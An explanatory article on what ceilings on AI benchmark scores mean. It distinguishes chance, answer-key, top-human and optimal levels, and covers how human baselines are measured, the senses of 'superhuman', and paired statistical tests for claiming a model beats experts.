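# Ceilings on AI benchmark scores: top human, superhuman and optimal performance

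## What a score ceiling is, and three levels it can mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scores on a new benchmark usually climb as developers release better systems, then level off. A score ceiling is the value at which they level off, or a value they could never pass. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that scores level off within months on evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years.

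Suppose the best models all score about 94% on a four-option multiple-choice test. This ceiling could mark any of several limits. It may be the score that the best human experts get. The answer key may be wrong on some questions. If 8% of the questions are faulty and a person with perfect knowledge matches the key on a quarter of those by luck, that person scores 92 + 2 = 94%. Some questions, such as whether a certain patient will recover, may not give enough information to settle the answer, so no amount of reasoning would get more of them right. Or current methods may have reached their limit, and a model built differently will score 97% next year.

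A ceiling can therefore mark the top human level, the answer-key ceiling or the optimum. A limit of present methods is different, because it comes from neither the test nor the people who take it.

### The reference levels

The table defines these levels and the two ends of the scale. It gives their values for a science test and for a task of predicting an event that has an 80% chance of happening on each trial.

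| Level | Definition | Four-option science test | Event with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale maximum | The highest value the metric can take, whether or not anyone can reach it | 100% | 100% |
| Chance level | The expected score of random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Answer-key ceiling | The expected score of someone who answers every sound question correctly, when some questions or keys are faulty | 94% in the example above | No constraint, if the record of outcomes is right |
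| Top human level | The true score of the best person or team | Unknown until someone measures it | 80% at most |
| Optimum | The best expected score any predictor could reach from the information given, with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the probabilities | 100% if every question is sound | 80% |

"Superhuman", in the strict sense, means better than the top human level on the same task under comparable conditions. A human baseline is a score that a stated group of people obtained under stated conditions, and it can be far below what the best person would score.

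All of these except the scale maximum are expected scores. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) expresses a system's performance as its expected score on each task, averaged over the distribution the tasks come from. A test can only estimate this, because it averages over a finite sample of tasks. With 200 questions, a model whose expected score is 94% will often score a point or two above or below that.

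### The metrics and their best possible values

Accuracy suits tests where the model names one answer. Log loss and the Brier score suit tasks where it states probabilities. For n questions:

- Accuracy = (number of correct answers) / n. Higher is better.
- Log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened on question i. Lower is better. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss in nats.
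- Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)², where fᵢ is the forecast probability of the event and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles every figure.

The optimum for each metric depends on p(y | x), the true probability of answer y given input x, where x is all the information available to the predictor.

- Best accuracy = the average over inputs of the largest p(y | x).
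- Lowest log loss = the average over inputs of −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x), summing over the answers y.
- Lowest Brier score, for a yes-or-no event with probability p(x) = the average over inputs of p(x)[1 − p(x)].

The accuracy formula holds because a predictor that must give one answer does best by choosing the most likely one, and it is then right as often as that answer occurs. The gap between this accuracy and 100% is the Bayes error. The lowest log loss is the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the predictor has seen the input.

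A simple example shows how the three metrics behave. A machine lights a lamp at random on 80% of trials, and nothing distinguishes one trial from another. Someone who always predicts "lit" is right 80% of the time, and nobody can expect to do better. Someone who predicts "lit" on a random 80% of trials, to match the machine's frequency, is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If the task asks for probabilities, the best forecast is 80% every time. Its log loss is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits, for a perplexity of 1.65. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

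A forecaster who says 90% every time still gets 80% accuracy when the forecasts are turned into yes-or-no calls, but the log loss rises to 0.54 and the Brier score to 0.17. For any constant forecast q, the expected Brier score is 0.16 + (q − 0.8)², so the excess over 0.16 comes entirely from miscalibration. Log loss likewise splits into the entropy plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. A forecaster who always says 100% has a Brier score of 0.20 and, at the first unlit lamp, an infinite log loss. Accuracy doesn't measure miscalibration, which is a reason to be wary of calling a model optimal based on its accuracy alone.

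Luck can also raise a score above the optimum for a while. Over 100 trials, the number of lit lamps has a standard deviation of 4, so a score of 84% correct would not be unusual.

### Questions that fix their answer, and questions that do not

A sound science question fixes its answer. Given the question "Which of these four elements has the highest melting point?", one option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so the largest p(y | x) is 1 and the optimum is 100%. It makes no difference that the question does not contain the melting points. The definition of the optimum grants the predictor full knowledge of the probabilities, and ignorance of chemistry is a shortcoming of whoever takes the test. If scores on such a test stick at 94%, the cause lies in the test or in the test-takers. (Granting unlimited computation matters as well, since some questions have one definite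 answer that no existing computer could work out.)

Prediction tasks are usually different. The input contains no hidden fact about the lamp that a cleverer predictor could find, but more input can raise the optimum. Suppose the machine has a gauge that reads high on half the trials and low on the other half, and the lamp has a 95% chance of lighting on high and a 65% chance on low. A better gauge might instead pick out the quarter of trials on which the chance is only 20%, with the lamp certain to light on the rest. In both cases the lamp lights on 80% of trials overall.

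| Information available | Best accuracy | Lowest log loss (nats) | Lowest Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Gauge that separates 95% from 65% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gauge that separates 20% from 100% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Extra information can never make the optimum worse, since a predictor can ignore it. But it improves the best possible accuracy only if it sometimes changes which answer is most likely. The gauge that separates 95% from 65% improves only the probability scores, because "lit" is the better guess at both readings. The optimum for a prediction task therefore depends on the inputs, and anyone who claims that a model is near the limit should state which inputs it had.

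Medical diagnosis falls between the melting point and the lamp, because the disease is already settled but the notes may not contain enough to identify it. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the records of 79 emergency patients as they stood at three stages of care. o1 listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases at triage, 69.6% after the emergency physician's examination and 79.7% at admission to the hospital. The physicians improved too, one from 54.4% to 75.9% and the other from 48.1% to 68.4%. Sampling error aside, the optimal score at each stage is at least as high as the best score achieved there, but these results don't show how much higher it could be. Comparing a score from triage with one from admission would be misleading,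 because the model and both physicians scored higher with the later records.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Burden calls "super-human performance" a vague term and lists what it could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's collective ability. Researchers and journalists have used the term, or near-synonyms such as "superintelligence", in roughly each of these senses.

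The weakest sense was common in language research. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of them. For most of the tasks, the human score came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, often with five of them voting on each of 100 test items. SuperGLUE results and the chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov both contributed to claims that machines outdo humans, but only the chess match involved someone near the top human level.

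The gap between an ordinary baseline and the best person can be very large. In the Atari video games used to test learning agents, the usual score sets a random player at 0% and a human baseline at 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records for 58 games on that scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known agent of the time, had a median of about 200%, which is above the baseline but far below the records. Later agents passed the baseline on all 57 games of the standard set, and their developers claimed superhuman performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected the claim and proposed using the world records as the standard instead.

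The emergency-room study compared o1 with experts but not with the best ones, so it did not measure the top human level. Brodeur and colleagues reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but their results are more mixed. On 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages, o1-preview (an earlier version of the model) earned a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians. On six other diagnostic cases, it led physicians with conventional resources by 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data do not rule out a tie. Even the clear wins were over typical physicians, though they may well be important for patients.

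At the high end, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's notion of artificial superintelligence as a system "more intelligent than all humans put together". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite standard, under which a superintelligence must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. It suggests picturing tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The standard includes a date because people get more done with better tools, so human performance rises over time. With no limit on tools, people could in principle match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Tools also affect "top human" scores, so anyone who reports such a score needs to say whether the person had, for example, a search engine.

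### Graded scales

A single line between human and superhuman leaves out a lot of detail, and several groups have proposed scales with more steps. The best known is Google DeepMind's scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how they compare with people, and separately by whether they handle a narrow task or a wide range of tasks.

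| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers, toxicity detectors |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
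| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill, so for a test of English writing, only people fluent in English count. Deep Blue's place at level 4 is a little surprising because it beat the world champion. Presumably one match victory is weaker evidence than Stockfish's current dominance over all human players.

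Percentiles depend heavily on the reference group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ranking a system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions. The 99th percentile on a law exam might be a decent law student in that sample, but someone exceptional among practising lawyers. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. *A Definition of AGI* puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means matching a well-educated adult, so the maximum is well below the top human level.

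An informal scale for games and other tasks adds a step that these lack. It runs from sub-human (worse than most people) through par-human (similar to most), high-human (better than most) and super-human (better than everyone) to optimal, where no better performance is possible. Computers play noughts and crosses optimally. At chess they are super-human, but no one has shown that they play perfectly. Superhuman performance is impossible on tasks where the best people already reach the optimum. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and anyone who has watched the lamp for a while can score 80%, the highest possible score on that task.

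### Measuring from limits instead of from people

Once AI systems surpass the best humans, a scale based on human performance can't measure even large differences between those systems, because all of them are simply rated "better than 100% of humans". *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) compares benchmarking against people to James Watt's horsepower, a unit that rated steam engines by the draught horses they replaced. Engineers later had a better standard in theoretical limits. The Carnot limit is the highest efficiency any heat engine can have, and the Shannon limit is the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably through a noisy channel. Engineers can tell that a communication scheme within 0.0045 decibels of the Shannon limit is very nearly optimal without comparing it to how well humans talk over noise.

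Varshney and colleagues point out that human performance becomes a statistical distribution along such a scale. They note that even animals have a place on it, such as great tits, which feed almost as well as the mathematics of exploration and exploitation allows. To calculate a score, one can replace the human baseline in the Atari formula with the optimum, which gives (accuracy − chance) / (optimum − chance). On the lamp task, where chance is 50% and the optimum is 80%, a person with 71% accuracy scores 70% and a model with 74% accuracy scores 80%. If the formula used the scale maximum of 100% instead of the optimum, the same model would score only 48%.

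Applying the idea to intelligence as a whole, rather than to single tasks, is more contentious. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound", so improving it is like making a ball rounder and eventually yields very little. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes this argument and calls it mostly wrong, but agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height. Genewein and colleagues describe a formal endpoint called AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition achieves the best average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approximate it from below. It also does not set the optimum for any particular benchmark, because a more specialised system may do better there.

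The Carnot and Shannon limits follow from closed theories that define every relevant quantity. No such theory exists for a single benchmark of photographs or exam questions, and Varshney and colleagues concede that in data-driven areas of AI the Bayes error is a fundamental limit only "in principle". The lamp's optimum was easy to state because the 80% was given. For most real prediction tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities first, and any error in those estimates carries over to the ceiling.

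## Measuring the top human level

To estimate the top human level on a new test, researchers have to recruit people, give them the questions and infer from their scores what the best person would get. The estimate depends on who takes the test, under what conditions and on which questions, and several of these choices can move it by 20 points or more.

### Whom to test

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects published human scores on AI benchmarks, which differ greatly between groups. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, crowdworkers scored 34.5%, while the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored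 90%. Each MATH score comes from one person, but luck is very unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

The term "expert" is imprecise. Two groups of PhD-level specialists scored 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and someone who knows one subfield thoroughly may know little about a neighbouring one. Where a public list of the best performances exists, as it does for video games, testers can use the record as the top human level instead of searching for the best people.

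Many claims of human parity use a reference far below the top human level. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, reported results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that test abstract reasoning. Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". The baseline was the median human, according to R&D World, and Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. A player who needed only 40% of the median number of moves would still be more efficient than Astra, and we can't tell from the median whether such players exist.

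### One person or a team

Pooling answers raises scores, sometimes by a lot. Suppose five people each get 80% of questions right and make their mistakes independently. The majority answer is right on 94% of questions, and at least one of the five is right on 99.97%. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller, and it disappears if they all make identical mistakes.

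The rule for pooling people's results matters as much as the number of people. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, the average crowdworker scored 77% and a human panel scored 98%. The panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two participants solved one or more of its parts within two attempts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, about 40 mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Together they scored 35%, counting every problem that any team solved. The best team's score can't be higher than that and may be well below it.

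The score of a team that confers and submits one set of answers is a fair candidate for the top human level. The number of questions that at least one participant got right is a fair candidate only if the participants could have recognised the right answers among the wrong ones.

### Time, tools, pay and practice

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much viewing conditions affect human scores on questions about images. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks for vision-language models (systems that process both images and text) and reduced each question to two answer options, so guessing would score 50% on average. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short a time to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

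| Image shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wants | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as the person wants | Before the image | 81.0% |

The gap between the worst and best conditions was 14 points overall and 24 points on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and took their time. A paper could have reported either group's score as "the human baseline".

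The tools participants use can matter even more. V\* is a benchmark about small details in large images, and its creators published a human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% in their most generous condition, even though participants had only two options to choose from. The researchers suggest that the targets may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Letting people zoom in might close much of the gap, and without zoom the score partly depends on the screen. Access to a search engine similarly affects scores on knowledge tests. If participants may also use an AI assistant, the score measures the person and the model together.

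Poor pay or low effort lowers human scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that this can make a dangerous capability look greater than it is, because the model then beats an artificially weak baseline. In their invented example of good practice, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of $50 to $200 based on their score, and rate their own effort afterwards.

Participants' practice gets less attention than their pay. People lose marks when a test's format is new to them, and for some tasks, such as guessing the next word of a text, almost nobody has trained. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attributes the highest human scores to a mixture of subject mastery, test-taking skill and familiarity with the benchmark. A team that wants to measure the top human level should probably give its participants practice items, with answers, until their scores stop rising.

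### Which items

Expert time is expensive, so people often answer fewer questions than the model does. Choosing those questions at random adds noise to the human score but no bias. When experts only answer questions in their own speciality, however, their average estimates what a well-chosen team would score on the full test, not what an individual would. For example, suppose a test covers ten subfields equally, and each expert gets 60% in their own subfield and 20% in the others. Each would score 24% on the full test, but their average on matched questions is 60%, which a team of ten specialists, one per subfield, could get on the full test.

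The answer format has to match as well. Kang and colleagues also had people answer 192 of their two-option questions with the original two to five options restored. Under the best viewing condition, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, mostly because people made fewer lucky guesses. Chance is 50% with two options and about 25% with the original ones, so people covered 47% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options and 44% with the original ones. Comparing a model's score in one format with a human score in the other would therefore introduce a difference of about 16 points that has almost nothing to do with ability.

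### Why the best observed score is too high

Luck tends to inflate the highest score in a group, so reporting that score as the top human level can overstate it. Suppose 20 experts each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 100 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5% (the exact binomial figure is 87.2%).

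More generally, if everyone has the same true accuracy p, the excess on n questions is about c√(p(1 − p)/n), where c is 1.16 for 5 people, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Testing more people increases this bias, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

The remedy is to choose the best person on one half of the questions and report that person's score on the other half. Luck on the first 50 questions doesn't carry over to the second 50, so in this example the reported score averages 80%, as it should. Swapping the halves and averaging the results uses all the data. Forecasting researchers do something similar when they pick "superforecasters" on past questions and score them on new ones.

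Real experts differ in ability, which complicates the remedy. The right-hand column of this table assumes that true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Average result with 20 experts and 100 questions | All equally good | Ability varies |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the best expert | 80% | 87.5% |
| Highest score on all 100 questions | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Chosen on one half, scored on the other | 80% | 84.3% |

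When ability varies, the highest score is still about 3 points too high, but the split-half score is now about 3 points too low. The split-half score is a fair estimate for the person chosen, but a choice based on 50 questions often misses the best person. It also has a standard error of about 5 points. Reporting both scores gives a rough range. If the budget allows, it is better to screen many people on one set of questions and then give a short list of them a long, fresh set. If the testers pick a winner from the short list, that person's final score has to come from questions that were not used to choose them.

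These corrections don't account for experts outside the sample. If a field has 1,000 experts with the same spread of ability, the best of them would have a true accuracy of about 93%, well above the best of a random 20. Even the inflated top score can therefore be lower than the top human level in the field, and the choice of whom to recruit matters more than correcting the scores.

### World records in Atari games

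In video games, world records show how well the best of thousands of players have done. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes the player who set the usual Atari baseline as a beginner. On a scale where that baseline is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%, and the mean is about 99,300% because in a few games the record is thousands of times the baseline. When the records are set to 100% instead, Rainbow's median score drops from 200% to 4.2%. Rainbow beat the record in only 2 of 58 games.

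Test conditions also affected these numbers. Many evaluations stop a game after 30 minutes and some stop it after 5. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score grows in proportion to time, so the longer limit gives it six times as many points. The human records took several hours of play, and nobody could have set them in 30 minutes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* therefore proposes letting games run almost without limit, stopping early only if the agent scores nothing for five minutes. It also proposes that the game randomly repeat some of the agent's actions, so that the agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. When Rainbow was retested with these random repeats and other standard settings, but still with the 30-minute limit, its median fell to 2.6% of the records.

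The records have their own selection bias. A record is a player's best game, perhaps out of thousands, whereas the proposed score for an agent is its average over 100 consecutive games. The record holder's average would be lower than the record, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages the agent. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, though. The same paper objects to similar selection in agents' scores, when developers report only the best version of an agent from training.

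### What published baselines leave out

Readers can allow for all these choices only if a benchmark's paper describes them, and few papers do. Kang and colleagues audited the 101 papers behind the image-question benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a software toolkit for testing vision-language models. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been well run, but readers can't tell from the papers, and the scores are hard to check. When Kang and colleagues compared three published scores with their own, the published Winoground score was within 2 points of their best condition, and the other two were 13 and 38 points higher.

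They recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they want, with the same items, options and scoring as the model gets. They call this a standard reference and warn against treating it as a human ceiling. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most participants got wrong, and many of these questions depended on small details.

Wei and co-authors proposed a general checklist for human baselines in 2025, after finding existing baselines neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it at nearly every point where they discuss human participants. The checklist covers setting the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. It also covers biased recruitment, pay, realistic time limits,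 and tests shortened or altered for human use. Wei and co-authors also call for the same statistics, with uncertainty, for people and models.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, turns such advice into something a reader can grade. It has 28 criteria for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting the minimum. These are the criteria for human baselines:

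| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for the choice of statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How the testers motivated people, and the time a typical question took |

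Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. The details of any baseline must appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else ran it and published it elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a full account of a badly run baseline would still earn full marks. To judge a claim about the top human level, a reader would also want each participant's score and an account of how the testers picked the best participant.

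*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's recommendations. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but they gave many of the details inconsistently and all omitted a few.

### Expert percentiles in safety assessment

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows the uses and limits of an expert baseline in safety decisions. Its questions cover practical problems in laboratory work, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The original version had 322 questions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties, while OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.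 *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) also found that o3 did twice as well as the experts on the text-only questions.

The percentile is more useful here than the ratio, because a model that scores twice the expert average could beat every expert or trail a third of them, depending on how widely experts vary. At the 94th percentile, o3 outscored nearly all of the experts, but roughly 6% did at least as well, so it was not superhuman in the strict sense. Percentiles near the top are also unreliable because they depend on a handful of people, some of whom may rank highly because of a lucky set of questions.

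Newer models score higher. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores for 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the July 2026 revision of the VCT and three related tests.

| Test | Questions used | Human reference | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, revised, text only | 107 of 279 | 21.1%, the experts' score | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33%, above the median expert on matched questions | 59.3% |
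| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31%, above the median expert on matched questions | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14%, above the mean of PhD biologists | 47.9% |

The models clearly beat typical experts on all four. The references can't show whether they beat the best experts, because each describes the middle of a group and Reflection AI gives no percentiles. Its account of the VCT also leaves out how many experts took part, how long they had and what tools they used, all of which STREAM requires.

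The VCT's scoring helps explain the low human scores. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker earns credit only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has seven statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 80% of statements correctly gets 21% of questions right (0.8⁷), while someone who judges 92% correctly gets 56%. A fairly modest difference in accuracy per statement could therefore produce the whole gap between the experts and the best open model.

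AI companies use the VCT to help decide on safeguards. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 and notes that the major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the VCT among the evaluations for CB-1, the threshold a model reaches if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare expert talent.

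For CB-1, a typical expert seems the right comparison, because the concern is that a model gives novices help they would otherwise need an expert for. Whether the world's best virologist could do better hardly matters. CB-2 is about rare talent, so a median score is much less informative, and testers would need scores from the very best people.

### Placing human experts on the Epoch index

Baselines from different tests are hard to combine. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind call a Rosetta Stone for benchmarks. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, then adjusts both until an S-shaped curve fits the scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the data by treating each type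 of human as another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | Nearby model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database at the time. The lab extended the trend in a straight line and forecast that models would reach the level of the top performers in about October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

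That interval leaves out the uncertainty about where the top performers belong, which is probably the larger problem. The estimates for most groups rest on only two to four scores. The top performers have two: a top player's 90% on GeoBench, a geography test, and the Olympiad medallist's 90% on the hardest MATH problems. Scores near the end of an S-shaped curve are a poor measure of capability, because the step from 90% to 95% represents as large a gain as the step from 50% to 68%. A few careless slips or faulty answer keys could therefore shift the estimate a long way. The estimate for the committee of experts is even less reliable. One of its two scores is the FrontierMath tally across all teams, and the other is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a test score.

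Missing scores distort the scale further. Crowdworkers have mostly taken common-sense tests that were hard for older AI systems but are easy for people, while skilled generalists have mostly taken difficult science tests. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain experts. To fix this, it removed eight benchmarks that people find easy. In another run, it kept those eight and filled in missing scores with guesses, such as 100% for experts wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, which suggests that missing data caused much of the problem. But a single scale also assumes that anyone who can do hard tasks can do easy ones, and although this is roughly true of people, models often fail at easy tasks despite succeeding at hard ones.

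The forecast may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, one of the two benchmarks the lab had cited as evidence that models had not yet reached elite human performance. More model scores won't show how far Astra is from the best mathematicians, because the missing data is on human performance. The lab recommends giving experts the easy and medium tests and average people the hard ones, and covering different kinds of skill consistently.

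## Showing that a model exceeds the top human

Once testers have found a strong candidate for the top human, they can check whether a model does better. The model and the person should answer the same questions under the same conditions, including time, tools and scoring. The testers then compare the answers question by question and calculate an interval for the model's true accuracy minus the person's. If the whole interval lies above zero, the model is very probably better than that person.

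### A paired test with 200 questions

Suppose a model gets 184 of 200 questions right (92%) and the best expert gets 176 (88%), with this overlap:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 170 | 14 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 10 |

The 180 questions on which both succeeded or both failed don't favour either side. Of the other 20, the model won 14 and the expert won 6. If they were equally good, each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

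p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 20. This is the exact McNemar test. By the usual standard of p below 0.05, the result does not show that the model is better.

The exact test is rather cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios and found an average of 2%, although the test allows 5%. The paper recommends a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Its false positive rate never went above 5% in those scenarios. In this example the mid-p version gives p = 0.08, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion.

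A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the lead could be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference between the two scores on each question, which here is +1, 0 or −1. The standard error is √[(0.10 − 0.04²)/200], or 2.2 points, where 0.10 is the share of questions on which only one side was right and 0.04 is the lead. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points. If the testers treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −1.9 to 9.9. Pairing the scores by question narrows the interval because the model and the expert find many of the same questions easy.

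Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points, with the same rate of disagreement, it gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 480.

A 90% chance of detecting the lead requires about 650 questions, and the exact test needs somewhat more in both cases. If the true lead is only 2 points, an 80% chance requires about 1,950. The testers should fix the number of questions in advance, since adding questions until p drops below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

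Asking the model each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, the smallest lead that can be reliably detected between two models is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. A person would remember the questions, so in a comparison with an expert only the model can answer ten times. The same formula then gives a smallest detectable lead of 10.8 points.

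Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

To show that a model beats every expert in a group, a developer must test it against each of them. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure defeats the claim. A correction is needed when a developer tests ten models and reports the one that won. Many comparisons are still reported without any significance test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine language models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

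### When people wrote the answer key

A paired test can't detect superiority on questions where the answer key is wrong. Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and the ranking would have been sound for decades. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Similarly, if a model spots a cancer no radiologist can see, the finding counts as a false positive unless someone checks whether the patient falls ill later.

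The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions because of a misconception that most experts share. An expert who shares it and gets 90% of the other questions right has a true accuracy of 85.5% but scores 90.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 94% on both kinds of question scores only about 89%, because its correct answers to the faulty questions are marked wrong. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

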